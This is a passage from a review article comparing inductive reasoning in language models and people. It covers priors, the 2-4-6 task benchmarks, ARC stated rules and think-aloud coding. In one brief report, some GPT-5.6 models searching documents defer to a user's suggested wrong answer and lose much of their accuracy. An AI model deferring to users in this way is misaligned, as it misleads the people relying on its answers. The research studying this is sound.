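Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that a language model generalizes unlike people, while Loo and colleagues conclude that a language model is the best available account of how people learn rules. Fine-tuning explains much of this conflict. On the wudsy data, GPT-4 without fine-tuning accounted for only about 42% of the variation in human answers, according to results from Ellis that Loo and colleagues cite. That is half as much as the fine-tuned Gemma accounted for, and it would seem to support Bazigaran and Sohn's conclusion.

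The tasks also differ in how much they reveal about a solver's bias. The number game provides one to four examples, all positive, while each wudsy rule comes with about 75 labeled objects. As evidence accumulates, the prior matters less, and solvers with quite different biases give the same answers. Loo and colleagues scored the whole sequence, including the early objects, but for most of it the solver had already seen a good deal of evidence.

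The Bayesian model also plays a different role in each study. Bazigaran and Sohn use it mainly as a standard, and o1-mini does badly partly because it is far from the Bayesian predictions. Loo and colleagues compare it with a language model, which does better because it is closer to people. A language model could be both far from the Bayesian predictions and closer to people than the Bayesian model is, because people also depart from those predictions.

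### Revealing a model's prior with a chain of questions

In both studies, the researchers had to propose a prior and check how well it fit. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) instead tried to recover GPT-4's prior from its answers. In one task, they told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked it to predict how long he would live. If it said 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked about a man of that age. They repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. After the first few rounds, the starting ages stopped mattering and the predictions settled into a stable distribution.

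In theory, this distribution is the prior. Suppose that across many chains each hypothesis, h, currently comes up with its prior probability, p(h). The researcher draws data, d, from each hypothesis, so the data come up with their overall probability, p(d). The solver then picks a new hypothesis at random according to its posterior, p(h | d). The new hypothesis is h with probability

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

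where the sum runs over all possible data. Once the chains have reached the prior, they stay there, and under fairly mild conditions they reach it from any starting point. Psychologists had already used such chains to study people's priors.

GPT-4's distributions looked similar to people's for the strength of causes, the bias of coins and everyday quantities such as the length of poems. For causes and coins, Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye, because the human data were available only as figures. They also used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes. Its predictions were only slightly better than those made by assuming that all strengths are equally likely, with correlations of 0.86 versus 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 versus 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

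The argument depends on the solver picking hypotheses at random in proportion to their plausibility. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that the method can mislead badly when a solver doesn't do this. In the coin task, the solver learns how many of 10 flips came up heads and predicts the number in 100 flips. Suppose a solver just repeats the proportion, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The researcher then simulates 10 more flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and gets perhaps 8, so the solver next predicts 80. The number of heads drifts in this way until it reaches 0 or 10, after which it can't change. The chains pile up at these two extremes, which looks like a belief that nearly all coins are completely biased, even though this solver has no beliefs about coins.

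GPT-4's chains in the coin task had piled up in this way, and so had the human chains. But people may also have been repeating the proportions they saw, so the resemblance may be less impressive than it looks.

Cui and Yu's remedy is to start the chains from different values, since a true prior will be the same whatever the start. For the solver that repeats proportions, the average number of heads stays the same from round to round, so if the chains start at 7 heads, 70% of them will end at all heads. GPT-4o-mini behaved much like this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, but none of these distributions piled up at both extremes. The two Claude models' distributions centered on fair coins. All six models they tested passed on life expectancy. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result is doubtful rather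 than refuted.

Another way to infer a model's prior is to find the assumptions that make its predictions most likely. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models (8 to 32 billion parameters) up to 49 points from an unknown function and had them predict the next value. They compared the predictions with Gaussian processes, statistical models that assume a certain degree of smoothness. The predictions were most likely if functions were assumed to be rough. But when Akata and colleagues ran the same test on predictions from a Gaussian process that assumed smooth functions, it also pointed to rough ones, because assuming roughness allows a wider range of answers. Correcting for this shifted some of the Qwen results toward smoothness. Any study that infers priors this way should also test its method on a solver whose prior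 is already known.

### Models that combine Bayesian inference with neural networks

Two papers from 2026 try to predict human induction more accurately by combining the two approaches. Both are also relevant to how language models behave on their own.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to suggest hypotheses. GPT-4 writes them in English, and each one also becomes a short program that can be checked against the examples. A separate Bayesian procedure keeps a small pool of hypotheses, favors short ones that fit the examples, and has GPT-4 revise the pool as new examples arrive. An earlier version by Ellis accounted for 81% of the variation in the wudsy data, about twice as much as GPT-4 alone.

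The small pool helps explain an order effect that Tenenbaum's model can't produce. When people see 30, 31 and 33, they think of numbers around 30. They tend to stick with this even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow, although six of the seven numbers are multiples of 3. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of 3 and disregard 31. An ideal Bayesian solver would reach the same conclusion in either order, because the product of the likelihoods is the same. A solver with only a few hypotheses in its pool may have dropped "multiples of 3" by the time the evidence for it arrives. The hybrid model reproduced the order effect. When the researchers cut its pool from 70 hypotheses to 20, it also reproduced the stronger effect found in people who had to memorize other numbers at the same time.

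In Zendo, a game about finding the hidden rule for arrangements of colored blocks, the hybrid model's match to people improved with more computation at first and then declined. So more capable models may not be better models of people.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) worked in the opposite direction, training a small neural network to imitate a Bayesian model and then training it further on human answers. They used the same 255 number-game sets as Bazigaran and Sohn, and kept 51 for testing. On these, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model. Given 66 and 78, for example, Tenenbaum's model assigns "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. People were much more drawn to even numbers. In both the number game and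 the wudsy task, people generally seem to prefer simpler rules than the theory predicts.

Tenenbaum's model only approximates how people generalize, so o1-mini's distance from it is an imperfect measure of how much o1-mini differs from people. Any study that scores a language model against a cognitive model should also score the language model against human answers on the same items.

Lake and colleagues also trained a network on human answers without the Bayesian stage. Its answers in the number game had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's, which shows that human data alone were not enough. Gemma needed no Bayesian stage to learn from the wudsy data, presumably because its training on text had already given it a useful bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues more generally that pretraining can give networks biases for learning from few examples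 and for rule-like behavior that researchers used to think required explicit symbols. On this view, fine-tuning on human answers, as with Gemma or Centaur, mostly adjusts existing biases.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues are more pessimistic about unaided language models, which they say either fail at these tasks or do not behave like people. Most of their evidence comes from GPT-4, however. They left out reasoning models, partly because developers train these to produce one answer that earns a high reward, whereas inductive reasoning requires considering many plausible answers. The behavior of o1-mini in the number game fits that description. But no one has compared versions of the same model before and after such training on this task, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues leave open whether future models could learn to weigh hypotheses without outside help.

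## Observing how people and models choose evidence: the 2-4-6 task

In the experiments described so far, the researcher chose the examples and the solver drew conclusions from them. Outside the laboratory, people often have to find their own evidence. A doctor who suspects an infection decides which test to order, and a programmer looking for a bug decides which input to try. These choices are part of induction because some tests would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two solvers with the same inductive bias can reach different conclusions if only one of them tries the case that exposes a mistake.

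The standard experiment on how people choose evidence is the 2-4-6 task, from 1960. Most participants tried cases that fit their own guess. Many psychologists have taken this as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models do the same.

### Wason's experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule they announced was wrong, he told them and they continued, for up to 45 minutes. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

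Most people first thought of a rule narrower than the correct one, such as numbers that increase by two. They tried sets like 8, 10, 12, were told that these fit the rule, and became confident. Six participants were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. Ten more were right at their second announcement, and 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. Those whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average before making it, compared with eight for those who were right.

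One student tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and announced that each number was two more than the last. When she was told this was wrong, she tried 1, 5, 9 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her third rule restated the second, and she eventually gave up. Every increasing set she tried had equal gaps, so the feedback could not show her that the gaps didn't matter.

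Wason checked each reason a participant gave against the set it was for and every later set, and counted the incompatible and compatible sets. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 for the six participants who were right at first and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. He considered whether number-series puzzles had taught the students to expect a single right answer, but thought the important finding was that their strategy tended to keep them from finding the rule.

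People's narrow first guess was reasonable, since the size principle from the number game also favors narrow rules that fit the examples. Wason picked an example that pointed to the wrong rule, so how people tested their guess afterwards matters more than the guess itself.

### When a positive test can expose a mistake

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that Wason's participants used a positive test strategy, which means trying cases that fit the hypothesis. Trying a case that doesn't fit is a negative test. Either kind of test can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis overlaps with the true rule.

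Suppose the hypothesis is "increasing by 2" and the true rule is "increasing", as in Wason's task. Every set that increases by 2 is also increasing, so every positive test gets a yes. Someone could run any number of positive tests, such as 6, 8, 10, without learning that the hypothesis is too narrow. Only a negative test can refute it. For example, 2, 4, 7 should get a no if the hypothesis is right, but it gets a yes.

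If the hypothesis is still "numbers increasing by 2" but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes the hypothesis. Negative tests can't refute it, because any set that doesn't increase by 2 also breaks the true rule and gets the no that the hypothesis predicts. If the true rule is "three even numbers", both kinds of test can refute the hypothesis, since 1, 3, 5 gets an unexpected no and 4, 6, 2 gets an unexpected yes.

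People usually don't know which situation they are in, but they may know roughly how common the thing they are looking for is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mushroom species are poisonous, and a forager's hypothesis also covers 100 species, of which 60 are poisonous. The hypothesis wrongly includes 40 species and leaves out 40 poisonous ones. A positive test checks one of the 100 suspected species and exposes a mistake 40% of the time. A negative test checks one of the other 900 and exposes a mistake only 4.4% of the time. In general, if the hypothesis and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose a mistake as a negative one, so positive tests are better whenever p is below one half.

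Klayman and Ha think most real problems are of this kind, so positive testing is a good default. It fails in Wason's task because the hypothesis covers far fewer sets of three numbers than the rule does. About one in six sets is increasing, while very few increase by exactly 2.

"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean trying cases that the hypothesis says won't fit, or trying the cases most likely to prove it wrong. These are the same in Wason's task but not in many others. Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980) that kept Wason's rule but called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED". Participants did much better, yet they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried positive tests of each.

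### *Failing to Falsify*

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task for eight models from 2024 and 2025. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning trace, which made 11 settings. The 16 test rules came in groups of four, and each starting set fit all four rules in its group. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Models played 80 games in each setting. In each game, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a set for 45 rounds. It learned whether each set fit the rule but got no feedback on its guesses.

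A game counted as a success if any guess was right. Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests incompatible with the model's latest guess by the number compatible with it. A lower ratio means more positive testing. The ratio was below 1 in all 11 settings. The table shows five of them and the effect of a remedy called Think-in-Opposites. This is an instruction, first developed for people, to pick a feature of an example and test a set that is opposite in that respect.

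| Model | Success | Ratio | Success with remedy | Ratio with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, no trace | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, with trace | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

Without a remedy, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B with no reasoning trace to 73% for Gemini. Settings with a higher ratio generally did better, both among those with a trace and among those without. But the ratio doesn't fully explain success. All three Qwen3 models succeeded more often when they wrote a trace, even though their tests became more one-sided, and the remedy helped QwQ-32B without changing its ratio.

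The other remedy, Dual-Goal, uses the DAX and MED labels and has the solver find both rules. Across the six settings with a trace, the two remedies together raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the other five settings, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The models' ratio usually rose under Dual-Goal, whereas people given those labels made fewer negative tests. This difference may come only from scoring, because a set that the solver expects to be MED is a positive test of the MED rule but is incompatible with the DAX rule.

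A smaller experiment suggests a partial explanation for the positive testing. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with traces, a list of possible rules, said all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Qwen3-32B's ratio was 1.00, compared with 0.14 in the main experiment. Perhaps it had mostly tested its own guess in the main experiment because it wasn't given alternatives to consider, although the shorter games may also have mattered. Adding Think-in-Opposites doubled the ratio to 2.05 but raised success only from 77% to 79%, so the additional negative tests helped little.

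Training can also change the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had produced when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction. Its success without the instruction then rose by about 23 percentage points on the 2-4-6 task and by 20 on a task in which the solver works out which objects switch on a machine. The gains for Qwen3-8B were smaller and not statistically significant.

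### Why these figures can't be set beside Wason's

Jhaveri and colleagues tested no people, and Wason's participants are a doubtful substitute even though some of the numbers are similar. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the students whose first announcement was wrong. Gemini's success rate was 73%, and 72% of the students eventually found the rule.

Both matches are accidental. Wason checked each reason against all later sets, so a student who kept moving to new ideas accumulated incompatible sets even if each set fit the idea that prompted it. Jhaveri and colleagues checked each test only against the guess just before it. They also pooled all games, so unsolved games, with 45 tests each, dominate the ratio. The success rates also come from different conditions. The students faced one rule and learned when an announcement was wrong, while the models faced 16 rules and could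 make dozens of guesses without penalty. The students also had a written record of their reasons, but the models could not see their earlier reasoning traces.

The choice of rules creates another problem. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument but count every compatible test toward bias because, they say, their rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "at least one odd", but others are narrow, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". If the rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "all positive", a compatible test such as 4, 6, 8 refutes the guess and no incompatible test can, yet the ratio would count the compatible test as a sign of bias.

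### *FALSIFYBENCH*

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games designed so that the player's first guess is likely to be too narrow. It uses categories of things instead of numbers, because the 2-4-6 task is very probably in the models' training data. The player sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has to find a broader one, such as "animal". The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The player has 20 turns in each of 100 games, and uses each turn either to test three new items or to guess the rule.

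In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat saw three sense organs, including the "third eye" of some reptiles. It tested other sense organs for a while and wrongly guessed "sensory organs". Then it tried heart, kidney and lung, which should have failed under its hypothesis. They fit the rule, and it correctly guessed "body parts".

Success rates among the 12 models ranged from 12% for GPT-5 Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the share of tests that were positive. Across models, the correlation between this share and the success rate was −0.78. Models trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces made 66% to 82% positive tests. Two reasoning models, GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-20B, made only 27% and 24%. They mostly tried cases that did not fit their hypothesis, so they did not share the bias that Wason described.

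The same pattern appeared within models. In GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in its failed games. Differences in ability between models can't explain this gap, but the difficulty of the games could. "Artifact" was by far the hardest rule and also had the most positive testing.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5 Mini judge how each hypothesis related to the rule. The hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns for nearly every model. The share of tests that refuted a model's hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and had a correlation of −0.94 with the share of positive tests. The design of the games almost guarantees this correlation, because a positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is too narrow.

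In each game, a second copy of the model gave the feedback and classified the tests. A person checked a sample of the feedback, and mistakes in it had no clear relation to success. The classification can still be wrong. In one failed game, GPT-5.2-Chat hypothesized that the words contain the letter o, tested "chair, car, computer", and then wrote that all three contain it. The test counted as negative because two of the words don't fit, but the model apparently meant it as a positive one. Nearly all of the model's failed games included at least one hypothesis about spelling, syllables or similar features. The benchmark didn't test any remedy. It had no human players either, so we don't know whether people who are stuck would try such rules.

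### Newer models with a wrong hypothesis

The tendency also varies among newer models. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. When the user first suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not detectably change for Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5.

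The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong largely because their searches found contrary documents much less often. GLM-5 lost 21 points even though it found contrary documents as often as before, so its error came later, in opening or weighing them. The task differs from Wason's because the hypothesis came from the user, and a model may simply defer to users. But the results count against the general claim that language models have a confirmation bias.

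### What a shared bias would show

A model that favors positive tests, as models did in all 11 settings in *Failing to Falsify*, may have a search process like the human one, in which a single hypothesis comes to mind and suggests the next case to try. The higher ratio when Qwen3-32B had a list of alternatives fits this account. But positive testing is a sensible default when the thing sought is rare, so any solver that has learned what usually works may adopt it. Positive testing is therefore a poor behavioral signature of a human-like process by the standards used earlier for property induction.

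A model may also have picked up the habit from human writing, which contains many examples of people checking a hunch by looking for cases that fit it. But people who write about Wason's task mostly warn against this, so a model that recognizes the task might make more negative tests than it otherwise would. *Failing to Falsify* used instructions close to Wason's own, so the models it tested may have recognized the task.

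The game's design can also contribute to the bias. Jhaveri and colleagues required a guess before every test, which may have encouraged models to test that guess. Design also explains why bias and success are linked in both people and models. If only negative tests can expose a mistake, solvers that make more of them will tend to do better whatever process they use, so finding the link in both groups is not evidence that they use the same process.

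### Games in which positive testing works best

The most useful control is a set of games in which the first hypothesis is too broad. For example, 3, 8, 41 suggests the rule "increasing numbers", but the hidden rule might be "increasing numbers, the last of which is odd". The positive test 5, 9, 20 then gets an unexpected no, while a negative test such as 9, 4, 1 would get a no under either rule.

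A researcher could give people and models a block of 20 games of this kind and a block of 20 of Wason's kind, with half of the solvers starting with each. In the new games, the link between positive testing and success should reverse. If the models that make the most negative tests still do best, the share of negative tests probably reflected general ability. Solvers won't know at first which kind of game they are playing, so their early tests will show their default, and later ones will show whether they learn which tests are useful. Part of this can be done without new games, because Jhaveri and colleagues published their models' full outputs, and someone could sort the existing tests by whether the guess was too narrow or too broad.

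This control separates a general habit from an effect of the game, but a model that copied the habit from human text would show it in both sets of games, as people might. To distinguish imitation from a similar search process, the researcher needs a condition that changes what people do and that training text rarely describes. According to Klayman and Ha, people test more widely when they have enough tests and no pressure to answer quickly. The researcher could therefore allow five tests in some games and 20 in others, using newly invented rules. Suppose 20% of people's tests are negative when they are allowed five and 40% when they are allowed 20, while a model's share is 30% in both cases. The model's average would match theirs, but it would not be choosing tests as they do. If a model's share of negative tests rose along with people's, its behavior would be harder to explain as imitation,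 especially if it could not predict the change when asked what people would do.

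## Coding the rules and reasoning that solvers state

With the methods described so far, researchers infer a solver's reasoning from its answers and the cases it chooses to test. They can also ask the solver to state the rule it found, or record what it says or writes while it works. They then code these reports, sorting the statements into defined categories so that they can count them and compare people with models. Coding can reveal differences that don't show in the answers, but only if the reports reflect what produced those answers.

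### Stated rules in grid puzzles

Some of the best evidence comes from puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as a test of humanlike general intelligence. As in the ConceptARC puzzles described earlier, the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. After a 2024 competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of one set of ARC puzzles. People had averaged 64% on a different set.

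In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such scores come from humanlike rules. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks. They had three models from 2025 (o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) return a rule in words with each answer grid. The models received the puzzles as images or as text, with digits for colors. The human data came from a 2023 study in which online participants saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers and described their rules.

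The researchers sorted the rules into three categories. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule, or shortcut, fits all the examples but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The table summarizes the rules that four solvers gave for a puzzle in which the top and bottom objects disappear from each grid. The models worked from text.

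| Solver | Rule | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove only the top and bottom objects | Intended |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions | Intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their color, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fit every example but produced the wrong test grid. Shortcuts can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row, but Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the correct answer.

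Some shortcuts are closer to the intended concept. In one puzzle from a group about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude looked for the color with the lowest density, meaning its number of cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works in the examples because the other shapes hide part of the bottom one, but it would fail if the top shape were a hollow frame. In this group, 71% of the models' text-based rules that fit the examples were shortcuts.

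Classifying rules takes judgment, so the researchers checked for consistency by having four annotators independently classify 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.70. That is good agreement, but they still disagreed on about one rule in seven, so small differences between solvers would be hard to trust.

### Where accuracy and understanding came apart

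The next table gives results for models that could write and run Python code. The second column covers only correct grids. The last column counts every task where the solver stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right.

| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Tasks with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57.3% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46.0% |
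| Claude, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 21% | 23.5% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 7% | unknown |

On text tasks, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, which supports the accuracy claim. But it gave the intended rule on only 57% of those tasks, so its accuracy overstates how often it found the concept. On image tasks, accuracy understates how often each of the three models found the concept, partly because of visual errors like those described earlier.

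Comparing models by accuracy alone can also mislead researchers about which one finds humanlike rules more often. On tasks given as text, o3's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Part of o3's advantage came from shortcuts that gave the right grid. The rest came mostly from tasks on which Claude stated the intended rule but returned a wrong grid.

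Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, using text and no Python. Overall accuracy and the share of each type of rule were stable, but a model's rules fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of tasks. Any two runs matched 66% to 71% of the time, less often than two annotators agreed about the same rule, so inconsistent coding can't explain all of the variation. The percentages in the table therefore describe a model's general tendencies, and we can't tell from a single stated rule, like Gemini's in the puzzle above, how the model usually approaches that puzzle.

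### How well the comparison with people holds up

People and o3 differ most in their use of shortcuts. When people got the grid right, 3% of their rules were unintended and 4% were incorrect, compared with 21% and 6% for o3 on text. This is evidence against the process claim for these tasks, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

People saw images, but most of the evidence about models comes from text. A person who saw only digits might also notice that the larger digit always wins, but nobody has tested this. Even when o3 received images, 30% of its correct grids rested on other rules, so the format may not explain the whole difference. This result isn't decisive, because o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers.

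The human data are also incomplete. The 2023 study did not collect rules for wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule overall. Even for correct answers, 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, because people can understand a concept and still describe it vaguely, but better human data would settle the question.

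The "intended" rule is the one the designers had in mind. People may find a different rule, but at least one participant gave the intended one on 476 of the 480 tasks.

Two further results suggest that the models relied on features of the text. In rules for correct answers, people more often used words such as "object", "shape" and "line", while the models more often used "cell", "row" and "value", among others. The researchers chose the words after reading the rules, and call this analysis preliminary. In another small experiment, they replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". Over two runs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. The digits are arbitrary labels, so a solver that had understood the shapes should have done about as well with symbols.

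Researchers can often infer how people misread a puzzle without asking them to state a rule. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, recorded every change that 260 people made to their grids while solving up to 75 ARC puzzles. People often gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers counted an error as common if at least five people submitted the same wrong grid. That many people are unlikely to produce the same complex grid by accident, so they probably misread the examples in the same way. A researcher can often work out the misreading from the grid, then check whether models make it too.

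### Whether solvers act on the rules they state

A stated rule is more informative if the solver also acts on it. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Hero's Journey*, a set of text adventure games in which the player must infer a hidden rule from accounts of earlier adventures. The accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule. In one game, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and the guardian's role determines the color. A ranger requires a colossal weapon and a berserker a grey one, so only a colossal grey weapon defeats a guardian who is both. In other games, the rule determines which extra step the player must take and when.

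The researchers scored both success and efficiency, because a player could eventually win by trying every weapon. If trying everything would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With nine possible weapons, efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.25 on the third and 0 on the ninth. The researchers multiplied average efficiency by the success rate. Separately, they asked each model to describe the rule and had Qwen3.5-27B rate the description from 0 to 2. Its ratings agreed with those of two human raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other.

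Six models played eight types of game. Across these 48 combinations, the rule score correlated with the game score at 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, scored near zero on the rules but still did fairly well at the games.

One possible explanation is copying. If the accounts mention three weapons and one is right, a player who picks among them at random will succeed a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues varied how many accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received. In one game, scores followed the success rate expected from such guessing, and fell as the accounts gave more evidence for the rule. In several other games, scores rose until the accounts were enough to identify the rule and then leveled off, as they would if the models were inferring it.

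A low rule score could also mean that a model had found the rule but described it badly. The human correlation comes from only seven people, who played one version of each game. The study shows that models' success and the correctness of their stated rules don't always match, but it gives only a rough idea of how much more closely the two match in people.

### How trace coding works

A stated rule reports where a solver ended up. To compare how people and models got there, researchers can code think-aloud reports and reasoning traces. Suppose someone working on the puzzle about top and bottom objects says:

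"The small ones disappear. No, in the second example a big one goes too. Maybe it's the top and bottom ones. So here I take out the red one and the blue one."

The researcher first divides the solver's report into steps. A step can take several sentences, and one sentence can contain several steps, so Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B find the boundaries in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*. Cutting at every full stop would be more uniform, but it would split some steps in two.

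The next step is to define the categories, with an example of each and rules for doubtful cases. In the report above, the person proposes a rule, tests it against an example, proposes another rule and applies it. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues instead used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education with six categories: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. It suits the mathematics problems they mainly studied, but it would be less useful for induction because it has no category for revising a hypothesis. Two solvers could have the same profile even if one dropped a rule at the first counterexample and the other kept it.

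Coders then practice on reports from outside the study until they all apply the categories in the same way. Ideally, they should not know whether a report came from a person or a model, since knowing could influence their judgments. The source is hard to hide because speech and model traces look so different, but rewriting the units in a uniform style before coding would help.

The researcher then measures reliability by having at least two coders work independently on the same sample. In Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' study, two people labeled 1,633 steps and agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Llama's labels agreed with each person's slightly more than the two people's labels agreed with each other. But Llama had already marked off the steps that it and the two people labeled, so these figures don't measure disagreement about where a step begins and ends.

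A comparison with people also needs human reports on the same problems, which Zoumpoulidi and colleagues did not have. They found that most of the models began by remembering and understanding, applied procedures in the middle and evaluated at the end. Almost any competent solver would show something like this order, because a solver can't check an answer before it has one. The apparent similarity to how a sensible person works is therefore weak evidence that the models reason as people do.

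Finally, the researcher compares the coded reports from models and people, problem by problem. The researcher can measure, for example, the share of steps in each category and what usually follows a given step, such as a failed test of a rule. As with ratings, the researcher should judge how closely models resemble people against how closely one group of people resembles another.

### Think-aloud reports from people

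Researchers usually collect human reports with the think-aloud method, whose standard account is by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Participants say whatever comes to mind as they work on a problem, which gives them less opportunity to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. Early studies had only one or a few participants because transcribing and coding the recordings took so long.

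Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of this work. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After exclusions, they had 4,947 recordings from 541 people. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the states the person had considered. For example, if someone with 2, 2, 4 and 6 said "six times four is 24, and two minus two is nothing", the graph would go from {2, 2, 4, 6} to {2, 2, 24}, then to {0, 24}, then to {24}.

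To check the graphs, two of the researchers coded 50 recordings by hand. They compared graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, but the best came fairly close. Each person took just over eight hours on average to code the 50 recordings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole collection in under two hours for $74.

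A longstanding worry about thinking aloud is that it changes how people think, so Wurgaft and colleagues had another 60 people solve some of the same problems silently. Those who thought aloud took longer on average (125 seconds compared with 118) and solved slightly fewer problems (49% compared with 53%, a difference that was not quite significant). But the same problems were hard in both groups, with a correlation in difficulty of 0.79, compared with 0.83 between two samples of people who thought aloud. There was no sign that speaking made people approach the problems differently.

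Players of the Game of 24 can check by arithmetic whether a combination makes 24, and they don't have to generalize from examples, so the game is not an induction task. The study shows that coding thousands of human reports is practical, but it gives no direct evidence about how people find rules.

### Human reports and model traces side by side

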